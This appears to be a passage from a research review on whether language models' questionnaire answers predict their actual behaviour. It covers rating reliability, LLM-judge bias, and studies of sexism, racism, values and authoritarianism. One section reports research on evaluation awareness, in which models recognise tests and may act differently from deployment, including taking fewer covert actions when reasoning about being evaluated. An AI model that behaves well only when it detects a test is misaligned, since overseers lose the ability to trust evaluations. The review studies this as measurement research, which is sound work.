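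Three LLM judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated the 2,500 replies on these statements. Contreras did not let a judge rate models from its own provider, in case it favoured a familiar style, so ten of the models had two judges and the rest had three. The judges' ratings of single replies correlated at 0.83 on average for guardedness but at 0.32 for deference. For three of the five constructs, the correlation was below 0.65, the minimum Contreras had set before collecting the data.

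Contreras also calculated six measures directly from the text: the number of words, the density of formatting such as headings and bullet points, the rate of exclamation marks, and the number of disclaimers, offers of further help and phrases that suggest a refusal. These measures are repeatable but may not measure the intended behaviour, so Contreras compared each one with the human ratings. Models that people rated as more verbose tended to write more words (a correlation of 0.44) and more disclaimers (0.41).

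The count of refusal phrases failed this check. People tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, with a correlation of −0.42. The list included advice to consult a doctor or lawyer as well as phrases such as "I can't". A model that fully explains the possible benefits and risks of magic mushrooms and then recommends seeing a doctor adds to the count even though it withholds nothing. The count also correlated at 0.39 with guardedness on the questionnaire, so without the check, a researcher could have wrongly reported that the questionnaire predicted refusals.

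There is also little evidence that three of the other counts reflect what people notice in a reply. Counts of offers to help, formatting and exclamation marks correlated with the matching human ratings at only 0.06 to 0.18, with confidence intervals that included zero. If the questionnaire fails to predict these counts, that is weak evidence that it fails to predict what people notice.

### Unreliable ratings lower the correlation

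The limit that reliability sets on a correlation is part of a wider effect that statisticians call attenuation: random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero, whatever its true size. The expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of criterion).

If the questionnaire is almost perfectly reliable, the ceiling on its observed correlation with Contreras's human ratings is about 0.56 (√0.31) for deference, the least reliable rating, and about 0.79 (√0.62) for guardedness, the most reliable. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.28 for deference and 0.39 for guardedness.

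Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. For verbosity, the correlation between the questionnaire and the human ratings was 0.40, which becomes 0.71 after correction. The corrected figure depends on the estimated reliability of the ratings. It would be 0.89 if their true reliability were 0.20, and 0.57 if it were 0.50. The correction also does not strengthen the evidence, because the confidence interval includes zero both before and after it. For guardedness, the correction changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18, so noisy ratings cannot explain why the questionnaire failed to predict it.

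Attenuation also affects comparisons between raters. The LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. Contreras takes this as evidence that the judges rate verbosity almost entirely by length, while people give length moderate weight. But dividing 0.44 by 0.56 to correct for noise in the human ratings gives 0.79, so much of the difference could come from having few human ratings.

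More ratings would raise the ceiling. If a researcher collects k times as many ratings of the same kind, the new reliability is

k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability).

Raising the reliability from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, which at the rate Contreras paid would cost about US$3,400 instead of US$380. The extra ratings would have to include new replies, because more ratings of the same dozen would not show whether they are typical of the model.

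For behaviour measured as a rate, researchers can estimate the ceiling by simulating how well a perfect predictor would do given the sampling noise in each model's measured behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* did this and excluded cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank the situations meaningfully.

### When LLM judges and people disagree

Attenuation concerns random error, but raters can also share a systematic error, which more ratings will not remove. Contreras found a possible example in responsiveness. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, even though agreement between the LLM judges and the human raters was 0.59. A researcher using only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked well for responsiveness.

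These three correlations are hard to reconcile if the questionnaire, the judges and the people all measure one thing. Suppose that a single underlying quality, real responsiveness, accounts for every correlation between them. Call its correlation with the questionnaire a, with the judges b and with the people c, none of them negative. Then the questionnaire and the people correlate at a × c, the questionnaire and the judges at a × b, and the judges and the people at b × c. Multiplying the last two gives

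(a × b) × (b × c) = b² × (a × c).

Since b² cannot exceed 1, the correlation between the questionnaire and the human ratings must be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations. In Contreras's unrounded data, that product is 0.32, but the observed correlation is 0.18. Noise in the human ratings would not by itself explain the shortfall, because it lowers the correlation and the product in the same proportion.

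One explanation is that the questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings both come from language models, while the human ratings do not. Contreras suggests that training may have given the models a similar standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Obvious features of style do not seem to explain the overlap, since the correlation between the questionnaire and the judges rose to 0.67 after statistical adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Barring judges from rating their own provider's models would not remove the effect of a standard that models from all providers share, and neither would checking that the judges agree with one another.

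With 25 models, though, the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.18 and 0.32 is −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.07. If the true difference is −0.14 and the interval narrows with the square root of the number of models, a study would need roughly 120 models for an 80 per cent chance of excluding zero. A direct test of whether 0.53 differs from 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.042, but that was one test among five constructs and would not remain significant after correction for the other four. An earlier version of the analysis had ruled out a single underlying quality, but the result weakened when Contreras corrected an error in scoring some items.

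The judges also saw 100 replies per model, while the people saw about 12. Having both rate the same, larger set of replies would help to separate a shared bias from sampling error. Giving the judge a simpler task would also reduce the risk. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, the judge only had to decide which of two actions an answer recommended, so a preference about how an assistant should sound was less likely to affect its rating.

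### Models that recognise a test

Even carefully rated replies come from a test, and a model that detects the test may behave differently in deployment, with real users. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. For every model, given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier research in which leading models, when asked, classified transcripts as tests or real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

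*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for covert misbehaviour in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated. Removing that reasoning could increase the covert actions.

Other research suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on it. It cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which a gap in compliance with requests exceeded 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. It also reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests,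 which is a particular concern for measures of caution and refusal. But results from one test of awareness may not apply to another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that benchmark results can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

How this affects a questionnaire depends on which parts of the study the model recognises as a test. If a model presents itself as careful on the questionnaire and also acts carefully in a task it recognises as a test, its answers will match its behaviour in that task better than its behaviour in real use. If it recognises only the questionnaire, its answers may match its behaviour in the task less well. If recognition changes the results of only some models, it can also alter how the models rank. A casually worded request about litter boxes probably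 gives fewer clues that it is a test than a dictator game or a list of four options does, which is another reason to prefer the more open criteria.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with deployment by counting how often the Beam model mentioned being tested in each. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The developers treat a high rate as a sign that an evaluation is unrealistic, but warn that a low rate does not show that the model is unaware of being tested, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

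## Comparing models with one another

People who use questionnaire scores to choose a model assume that the scores rank models in roughly the same order as their behaviour does. Four studies each tested this on more than a dozen models. In all four, answers picked from a scale predicted the models' ranking on open-ended tasks poorly or not at all. Two results are more promising, one for verbosity and one for questionnaires that models answered in their own words, but both have wide margins of error.

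### Questionnaires about the habits of models

Most earlier research used questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between scores and behaviour had two possible explanations. Models' self-descriptions might contain little information about what they do, or the human concepts might not fit models. For example, if models do not differ in extraversion, no extraversion score could predict much about them, even if every answer were accurate.

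To avoid concepts that fit models poorly, Contreras asked about habits that earlier research had found to vary between models, such as agreeing with users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. One statement describes a user who states an opinion the model disagrees with, and continues: "I tend to express agreement rather than voice my objection". If scores on statements like this also fail to match behaviour, researchers cannot blame concepts borrowed from human psychology. Contreras claims only that the new statements make a failure easier to interpret, not that they predict behaviour better than the old ones.

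The five constructs meet the usual standards of internal quality. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a construct's items rise and fall together, ranged from 0.930 to 0.974 out of a maximum of 1. Factor analyses of the first 15 runs and the last 15 produced nearly identical groups of statements. Both halves came from the same 25 models, however, so this does not show that the groups would reappear in other models. The constructs also seem distinct from the Big Five personality traits. When the models took the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the largest correlation between a construct and a Big Five trait was 0.53, for boldness and extraversion. It was not statistically significant after correction for the 25 comparisons.

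A weaker version of the objection still applies, because Contreras found the five constructs by looking at which answers go together, and models' behaviour may not group in the same way. The ratings give some reassurance. Agreement between human raters and LLM judges about the models averaged 0.51, which would be unlikely if the models' behaviour did not differ in these respects. For deference, however, agreement was only 0.25 and its interval included zero, so it is unclear whether models differ in deference in a way that raters can recognise.

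The questionnaire scores barely correlate with the human ratings. The last column of the table shows what each correlation is estimated to be if both measures were perfectly reliable.

| Construct | Correlation with human ratings | 95 per cent interval | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.14 |
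| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | −0.18 |

The average of the five observed correlations is 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Suppose someone takes two models at random and bets that the one with the higher questionnaire score will also have the higher rating. If both measures roughly follow a normal distribution, the probability of winning the bet is

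½ + arcsin(r) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. For a correlation of 0.09, that is 53 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. For verbosity's 0.40, it is 63 per cent.

Noise in the ratings explains only part of the shortfall. Given the reliability of the measures, Contreras could have observed an average correlation of at most about 0.65. If the relationship is equally strong for every construct, the upper end of the interval, 0.18, corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.28. The equivalent figure for people is about 0.53, which a trait questionnaire that correlates at 0.20 with single acts approaches as researchers average over more acts. That figure relies on one old estimate of how consistent people are across situations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these scores predict models' behaviour less well than personality questionnaires predict people's.

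Guardedness is the most informative of the five, because its ratings were the most reliable and it is the closest to what people mean by a cautious model. Llama 4 Maverick's guardedness was 0.32 standard deviations below average on the questionnaire but 1.92 above average in the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.98 below average on the questionnaire and 0.27 above it in the ratings. The upper limit of the interval for the correlation is 0.16, or 0.27 using the Fisher formula. A weak positive correlation is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely, at least for ratings averaged over all 20 requests. The four requests that Contreras matched to guardedness gave a more favourable but very uncertain result.

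An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness because of a scoring error. Contreras had averaged the items in each construct without reversing those that ran in the opposite direction. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones, so models that should have ranked high tended to rank low. The correction did not change the conclusion that the scores predict behaviour poorly, and verbosity still had the only sizeable correlation with human ratings.

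Contreras examined the verbosity result further by correlating the models' verbosity scores with the ratings of their replies, separately for each request. The correlations averaged 0.22 and were positive for 13 of the 20 requests, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.008). Because this test treats the requests as the sample, it is evidence that the relationship holds across requests for these 25 models, but not that it would hold for other models. Contreras also analysed all 906 individual ratings, allowing for the fact that many concerned the same model. The relationship was statistically significant under one method of making this allowance but not under two more conservative ones.

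Even if the relationship is real, verbosity scores do not predict how much a model writes. Their correlation with word count was only 0.12 (interval −0.23 to 0.47). Many of the questionnaire's statements concern disclaimers, introductions, warnings and offers to continue, and a short reply can include all of these. The scores correlated at 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and at 0.35 with the number of offers to help further. Of the six text measures, only offers had an interval that excluded zero (0.01 to 0.64), and one such result in six could be chance. Counting words is a better way to find a model that gives short answers.

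The ranking also depends on the question format. The models' order on the multiple-choice scenarios was unrelated to their order on the statements, so a researcher who had used the scenarios would have drawn up a different shortlist. Contreras suggests that a survey prompt may bring out a survey-taking persona, in which case the gap might be between formats rather than between self-description and behaviour. Even then, the scores would be no more useful for choosing a model.

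### Scenarios built from the questionnaire

The 20 requests in Contreras's study match the questionnaire only loosely, so a model's answers could describe its habits accurately and still fail to predict the ratings if the requests called for different habits. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their advice scenarios on the questionnaire statements. They asked 25 models how far they agreed with each statement, from 1 to 7, then compared the answers with the actions the models recommended in the corresponding scenarios.

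The researchers also tested whether their human reviewers could tell if a scenario matched its statement. The reviewers normally rejected 8 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, the reviewers rejected 87, and the other 13 happened to make sense. Mismatches between statements and scenarios are therefore unlikely to explain a poor correlation.

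Taubenfeld and colleagues also made the main comparison fairer by leaving out the scenarios on which at least 70 per cent of people agreed. For example, a model might generally recommend seeing things from the other person's point of view but advise against it when that person's opinion is harmful. Almost anyone would make the same exception, so it would be unfair to count this as a contradiction.

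Every model rated itself below 4, the midpoint of the scale, for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. Models often agreed that people should think before acting, then advised users to act at once.

This contrast is less striking than it appears, because a rating out of 7 and a percentage of recommendations have no common unit. In each of the remaining scenarios, between 30 and 70 per cent of people also preferred the impulsive action. Someone who scores 3 out of 7 for impulsiveness might well choose the impulsive action half the time in them. Taubenfeld and colleagues recorded which actions people preferred but do not report those people's questionnaire scores, so there is no human baseline for judging whether the models' gap is unusual.

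For someone choosing a model, the ranking matters more than this gap. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-ratings often failed to predict how models ranked on each of the four traits. The relationship was even weaker when they included the scenarios on which people agreed, so excluding those scenarios did not obscure a strong relationship. However, they present the comparison as scatter plots, with no correlation coefficients in the text. With 25 points, a correlation of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from no correlation by eye. The study is good evidence against a strong relationship but cannot rule out a weak or moderate one.

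The choice of models could also have weakened the correlation. The 25 models came from nine developers and ranged from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. In scenarios where eight out of ten people agreed, the models with fewer than 25 billion parameters were often only slightly better than chance at siding with the majority. Their recommendations in harder scenarios may reflect a failure to understand the situation rather than a tendency to be impulsive or assertive. Calculating the correlation separately for the larger models would show whether the smaller ones weakened it.

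Models might also use the rating scale differently. If one model answers 6 where another would answer 5 for the same degree of agreement, their scores are not comparable, even if both describe themselves accurately. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem in an appendix by analysing each model separately. For each statement, they compare the model's agreement with how often it recommended the corresponding action, averaged over the scenarios based on that statement. The relationship was still inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, meaning that models tended to give less support in their advice to the statements they agreed with more. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a lack of any dependable relationship, not as evidence that models systematically do the opposite of what they endorse.

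The most serious criticism is that the instruction to commit to one action suppresses hedging. Taubenfeld and colleagues added it, along with a two-sentence limit, because models in early trials often listed many considerations and concluded that both options were possible. If a user asks whether to book a trip before an offer expires, a model that rates itself low on impulsiveness might normally tell them to check their savings first and explain how to decide. If it had to choose between booking now and missing the offer, it might choose to book. Its questionnaire score would then match its usual behaviour but not its behaviour in the test.

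The researchers defended the instruction not to hedge with their finding that models often had an underlying preference even when their unrestricted replies were non-committal. But the results apply only to advice given under that instruction. They do not show whether self-ratings would predict how often models hedge without it.

### Prejudice in letters and housing advice

A questionnaire has a good chance of predicting a model's behaviour when the task asks for advice on the subject of one of the questionnaire's statements. Users of a questionnaire about prejudice often want to predict less closely related behaviour, such as whether a model will treat people unfairly in a task that never mentions prejudice. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tests this for sexism and racism, and also covers moral values. Seventeen models answered the questionnaires, but the comparison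 with behaviour includes only 16 because one, Centaur, did not follow the task instructions well enough.

The questionnaire on sexism, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, covers both openly hostile views, such as the claim that women seek power by controlling men, and the apparently flattering view that women are pure and need men's protection. For the task, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words from five lists and calculated how much more often each model used stereotypically male words, such as "leader", for men and stereotypically female words, such as "warm", for women.

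The questionnaire for racism was the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, which asks, for instance, whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. The task was housing advice: in each of 200 prompts, a white or Black user moving to one of ten American cities asked the model to choose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Each neighbourhood had an opportunity index that combined seven measures, including income, poverty and unemployment. A model's racism score on the task was the average index of the neighbourhoods it recommended to white users minus the average for Black users.

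The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a respondent gives to care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. GPT-4o, which was not one of the models studied, judged whether the advice supported a given action. Its judgements matched the researchers' labels for 88 of 100 answers.

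None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. For sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire scores and task behaviour were negative and ranged from weak to strong, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to show more prejudice in what they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit" in a reference letter and used many similar words for other female candidates. For moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

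Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (0.47), and those that gave more weight to authority scored higher on the flattering kind of sexism (0.43). Models that gave more weight to fairness scored lower on the hostile kind (−0.37). Psychologists normally count such patterns as evidence that a questionnaire measures what it should. Here the scores were consistent across three questionnaires but did not match what the models did.

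Model size alone could produce a negative correlation. Within model families, larger models tended to show a bigger racial gap in their housing advice and to score lower for racism on the questionnaire. One possible reason is that larger models contain more information about both which answers people find acceptable and which neighbourhoods people associate with which groups. A small model with little information about Chicago cannot easily steer users by race, whatever its questionnaire score. An analysis that held size constant would show how much of the correlation remains.

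The measure of sexism in the letters also has a flaw. Its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The sentence "I recommend her for her patience" therefore contains two words from the list, while "I recommend him for his patience" contains one. This makes letters about women look more stereotyped for purely grammatical reasons. It could also affect the ranking of models, because it probably raises scores more for models that use pronouns more often instead of repeating the candidate's name.

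Some of the questionnaire scores were unreliable too. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B to only 28 per cent of the racism items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to 86 per cent of the sexism items. A score that depends on the order of the options cannot be expected to predict behaviour, so unreliable answers from the smaller models may have weakened any positive relationship between scores and behaviour, but they would not explain a strong negative one.

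Finally, the sample has only 16 models. Even if they were independent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.50 in either direction before its 95 per cent interval excluded zero. They are not independent, since they come from only four developers (Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba). The weak correlations are compatible with moderate relationships in either direction. The strong negative correlations are more informative, but a few differences between the four companies could account for them.

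### Answers in the model's own words

All the questionnaire scores so far come from closed-ended answers, so it is unclear whether the problem lies in the statements or in the way models respond to them. Einwiller and colleagues tested this by presenting the same statements about authoritarianism in two formats. One statement was that a country needs "a decent dose of law and order" more than it needs additional civil rights. In the closed-ended version, the model picked its level of agreement from a scale. In the open version, it reasoned about the statement step by step in its own words. A response to the open version counted as authoritarian only if three LLM judges, developed in different parts of the world, all agreed.

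The researchers measured the models' open-ended behaviour with 1,000 realistic requests for writing on political topics, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. They chose requests that did not demand a particular viewpoint, then used another LLM judge to detect authoritarian views in the replies.

Across 14 models, the closed-ended scores correlated with behaviour on these requests at 0.01, and the open responses correlated with it at 0.65. The format seems to matter a great deal, but 14 models are too few to be sure. For the closed-ended scores, the Fisher formula gives an interval of roughly −0.52 to 0.54. This means the scores could correctly predict which of two models will show more of the behaviour anywhere from 33 to 68 per cent of the time, so they might be misleading or moderately useful.

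The interval for the open version, 0.02 to 0.91, is just as wide. At the lower end, the bet succeeds 51 per cent of the time, so the questionnaire is worthless for choosing a model. The questionnaire would be one of the best predictors in this field at the upper end, where the bet succeeds 86 per cent of the time.

The data do not settle whether one format is better than the other either. That depends partly on how closely the two sets of scores agree. By Steiger's test, a standard comparison of two correlations that share a measure, the difference between the correlations of 0.01 and 0.65 has a p-value of about 0.08 if the two formats' scores are uncorrelated across models, and about 0.015 if they correlate at 0.5.

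The correlation of 0.65 may also be too high, because LLM judges rated both the open responses and the replies to realistic requests. One of the three judges of the open responses was a Google Gemma 4 model, and the judge of the realistic replies was a Gemma 4 model fine-tuned for the task. If Gemma tends to misread a particular model's writing style as authoritarian, that model will score too high on both measures. The closed-ended scores involve no judge, so this overlap cannot inflate their correlation with the realistic replies.

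Errors that affect all models equally are less of a concern. Einwiller and colleagues corrected the rates for the judges' mistakes with the formula

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The true positive rate is the share of authoritarian responses that the judges correctly identify, and the false positive rate is the share of other responses that they wrongly label authoritarian. Uncertainty about both rates makes the estimates for individual models very imprecise. GigaChat's estimated rate of authoritarian responses on the open questionnaire was 79 per cent, with an interval from 52 to 100. But the correction multiplies every model's rate by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount, so the correlation across models is unchanged.

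The closed-ended rates were far more precise, with margins of error mostly within about five percentage points, but they showed no relationship with behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire also gave precise scores that were not useful for predicting behaviour.

A few models probably account for much of the correlation in the open format. Einwiller and colleagues single out Grok 4.1, EuroLLM and GigaChat as more authoritarian than the rest, and these three also had the highest rates on the open questionnaire among the finished models, at 52, 52 and 79 per cent. An open questionnaire may identify a few unusual models but be unable to rank the others. That would be useful for screening, but less useful to a buyer choosing only among typical models.

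In one comparison that avoids differences between companies, Einwiller and colleagues tested a small model, Olmo 3, at four stages of training, from the initial text predictor to the finished assistant. All three later stages gave more authoritarian answers to the closed-ended questionnaires than the initial model. On realistic requests, the later stages gave authoritarian responses less often than the initial model, which was itself no more authoritarian than other assistants. Someone relying on the closed-ended scores would have concluded that training had made the model more authoritarian, when its writing had become slightly less so. The comparison covers only one model, however, and few developers release the intermediate versions needed to repeat it.

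If open responses predict behaviour better, one likely reason is that they resemble it more closely. In both cases the model composes an argument about a political subject, whereas in a closed-ended item it picks one option. But the open format also loses some of the efficiency that made questionnaires attractive, because every response needs several judges and the judges need to be checked against people. A researcher who has set up a system for judging free text could use it on responses to realistic requests instead.

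### How much the results rule out

The four studies used different questionnaires and measured behaviour differently: by people's ratings, by recommended actions, by word counts and neighbourhood choices, and by authoritarian views in political writing. A flaw in any one measure could not explain why closed-ended scores performed poorly in all four studies. But the samples overlap, which makes the agreement less impressive. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 appear in both Contreras's study and Einwiller and colleagues' study, and three sizes of Gemma 3 appear in two of the other samples. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the same models behaving the same way each time.

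Only Contreras provides an interval narrow enough to make a moderate correlation unlikely, and only for the average of five constructs. That average could hide one construct that the questionnaire predicts fairly well, and verbosity is the obvious candidate. The other studies are less conclusive. A correlation of 0.3 between closed-ended scores and behaviour would be compatible with the results for authoritarianism and the scatter plots from Taubenfeld and colleagues. It would be harder to reconcile with the strongest negative correlations in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, though not with the weaker ones.

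The studies also cover different generations of models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* covers the oldest set, from Llama 3.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models tested by Taubenfeld and colleagues and by Einwiller and colleagues are from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, while Contreras tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The oldest models gave the most negative correlations, but only they answered questions about sexism and racism, so their age may not explain the difference.

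Results from these models may not apply to later ones. A between-model correlation depends on how each developer trained its models to describe themselves as well as on how they behave. If one company changed how its models answer questions about caution, the correlation could rise or fall even if no model became more or less cautious.

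## Comparing values and traits within one model

Three studies address whether a model's replies favour the same values as its questionnaire answers, for example benevolence over power. All three use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the same ten values.

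### Ranking values by the probability of replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares two profiles of each model, one from questionnaires and one from replies to users. It covers a small and a large version of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, all of which are open models. Each model answered a long and a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (40 and 21 items) and of the Big Five Inventory (44 and 10 items). The researchers presented the answer options in forward and reverse order and averaged the results.

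To measure behaviour, they used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five prewritten replies each. The queries come from conversations with chatbots, from Reddit and from the advice column Dear Abby. To find out which values the replies express, the dataset's creators had 681 people complete the short questionnaires and rate how similar replies were to their own thinking. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply counts as benevolent, for example, if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' benevolence scores. This method produced 286 links between replies and values, and 228 between replies and traits.

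A model's score for a value depends on how probable the model finds the replies linked to that value. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply, based on the text before it. The product of these is P(r | s), the probability of the whole reply r to query s. This number is minute, so the researchers use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The score for value c is

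score(c) = (1 / N) × Σₛ [(1 / nₛ) × Σᵣ log P(r | s)],

where N is the number of queries with at least one reply linked to c, and nₛ is the number of those replies for query s. Suppose one query has two benevolent replies, with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one, with −140. The averages for the two queries are −160 and −140, so the benevolence score is −150. Averaging within each query first prevents a query with several benevolent replies from dominating the score.

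These scores rank the ten values. If d is the difference between a value's rank here and its rank on the questionnaire, and n is the number of values, the rank correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

The table gives the average correlation for the eight models. The last column uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, which reduces the effect of reply length.

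| Rankings compared | Average ρ | Range across models | Average ρ, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short values questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Replies and long values questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Replies and short values questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Long and short Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 | 0.21 to 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long Big Five questionnaire | 0.26 | −0.50 to 0.90 | 0.17 |
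| Replies and short Big Five questionnaire | 0.11 | −0.80 to 0.90 | 0.14 |

In all eight models, scores on the two values questionnaires matched each other more closely than they matched the replies. If the difference were equally likely to go either way in each model, all eight would go this way by chance once in 256 times.

The questionnaires did, however, agree with the replies that benevolence ranks above power. All eight models rated benevolence above power and gave a higher average log-probability to benevolent replies than to replies linked to power. Benevolence ranked first in the replies of seven models and second in those of GPT-OSS 120B. The questionnaires and replies differed on the other values and on how low power ranked. Power came last on the long questionnaire in seven models, but its rank in the replies varied from third to ninth. A user could therefore trust the questionnaire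 result that benevolence outranks power, but that result doesn't help distinguish between the models, because it was the same for all eight.

### Problems with the measure of replies

The researchers also tested whether questionnaires and replies are related in people, because low agreement in a model would be unremarkable if they were not. They used 559 of the raters, whose questionnaire answers they could match to their ratings. They divided these people into five groups, used four groups to link replies to values and traits, and tested the links on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test group. People gave higher ratings to replies whose values matched their own questionnaire profiles, and also to replies whose traits did (p = 0.001 for both).

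The relationship was tiny, though, with correlations of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits after adjustment for differences between replies, people and queries. The match therefore explained less than half a per cent of the remaining variation. These correlations are for single ratings, and averaging over many replies would probably raise them. But most people had rated replies to only eight queries, too few for a dependable profile of each person. The check therefore gives no human figure to compare with the models' 0.31, and it does not show that models are less consistent than people.

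Some of the links between replies and values may also be false. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching a correlation of 0.30. Across the 5,200 pairs of replies and values, about 110 would reach that correlation by chance even if no reply expressed any value, which is more than a third of the 286 links found. False links add noise that weakens the agreement with the questionnaire.

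Reply length is another problem, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole reply. If a 50-token reply has a log-probability of −100 and an 80-token reply has −140, the shorter one has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average per token (−1.75 compared with −2). Neither method is clearly right. The total is the probability of the exact reply, but it favours short replies regardless of content. The average removes much of that advantage, but no longer measures how likely the model is to produce the reply. Under both methods, the questionnaires agreed with each other much better than with the replies. But the modest positive correlation for values disappears under the per-token method, so it is weak evidence that the questionnaire predicts anything about replies.

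The scoring formula also lets differences between queries affect how values rank, because it does not compare each reply with the other four replies to the same query. Benevolence scores come from 11 queries and power scores from 45, so if the 11 queries have short or predictable replies, benevolence will rank high for reasons unrelated to values. Subtracting the average log-probability of all five replies to each query would remove this effect.

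To check how probable the prewritten replies were, the researchers also had each model write ten replies to every query and ranked these by probability together with the five prewritten ones. The most probable prewritten reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For both Gemma models the median was 11, so for at least half of the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any prewritten one. For four other models the median was 1, perhaps partly because their own replies were longer. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not establish how often a model would write the prewritten replies.

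Rankings of five traits are especially coarse, and two random ones correlate at 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time, so the correlations for single models mean little. For example, the trait ranking from Qwen3 235B's replies correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the long Big Five questionnaire but at 0.05 with the ranking from the short one, and the two questionnaire rankings correlated with each other at 0.21. The rank of neuroticism in the replies depends on just five queries.

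The study is therefore good evidence that questionnaire profiles do not match this measure of replies, but weaker evidence that they do not match what models write. One reason is that replies linked to the same value did not receive similar probabilities, so a ranking built from them may be too unreliable for any questionnaire to predict. Splitting the queries into random halves and comparing the two rankings for each model would help to show whether the rankings are reliable, although the formula's bias towards short replies could make the two halves agree even if the rankings were meaningless.

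### Demographic personas

The same researchers tested whether changes in a model's questionnaire profile also appear in its replies. They told seven of the models to take on one of eight identities: male or female, aged 20 to 39 or over 80, right-wing or left-wing, and with or without a university education. They then measured how each identity changed a model's value profile. For comparison, they calculated how each group's values differed from the overall average among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey.

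Each change consists of ten numbers, one per value. The researchers compared the models' changes with the human differences using cosine similarity, which is +1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On the long values questionnaire, the average similarity was 0.60. It was highest for the younger identity (0.95) and lowest for the female one (0.06). The average for the replies was −0.03.

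When models were told to take on an identity, their questionnaire answers shifted in the same direction as the differences found in people, but by more. People over 80 scored 0.31 points higher than average on security and 0.52 lower on stimulation. Models told to be over 80 raised their security rating by 1.33 points and lowered their stimulation rating by 1.27. Across all identities, the models' changes were about three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of values in each profile.

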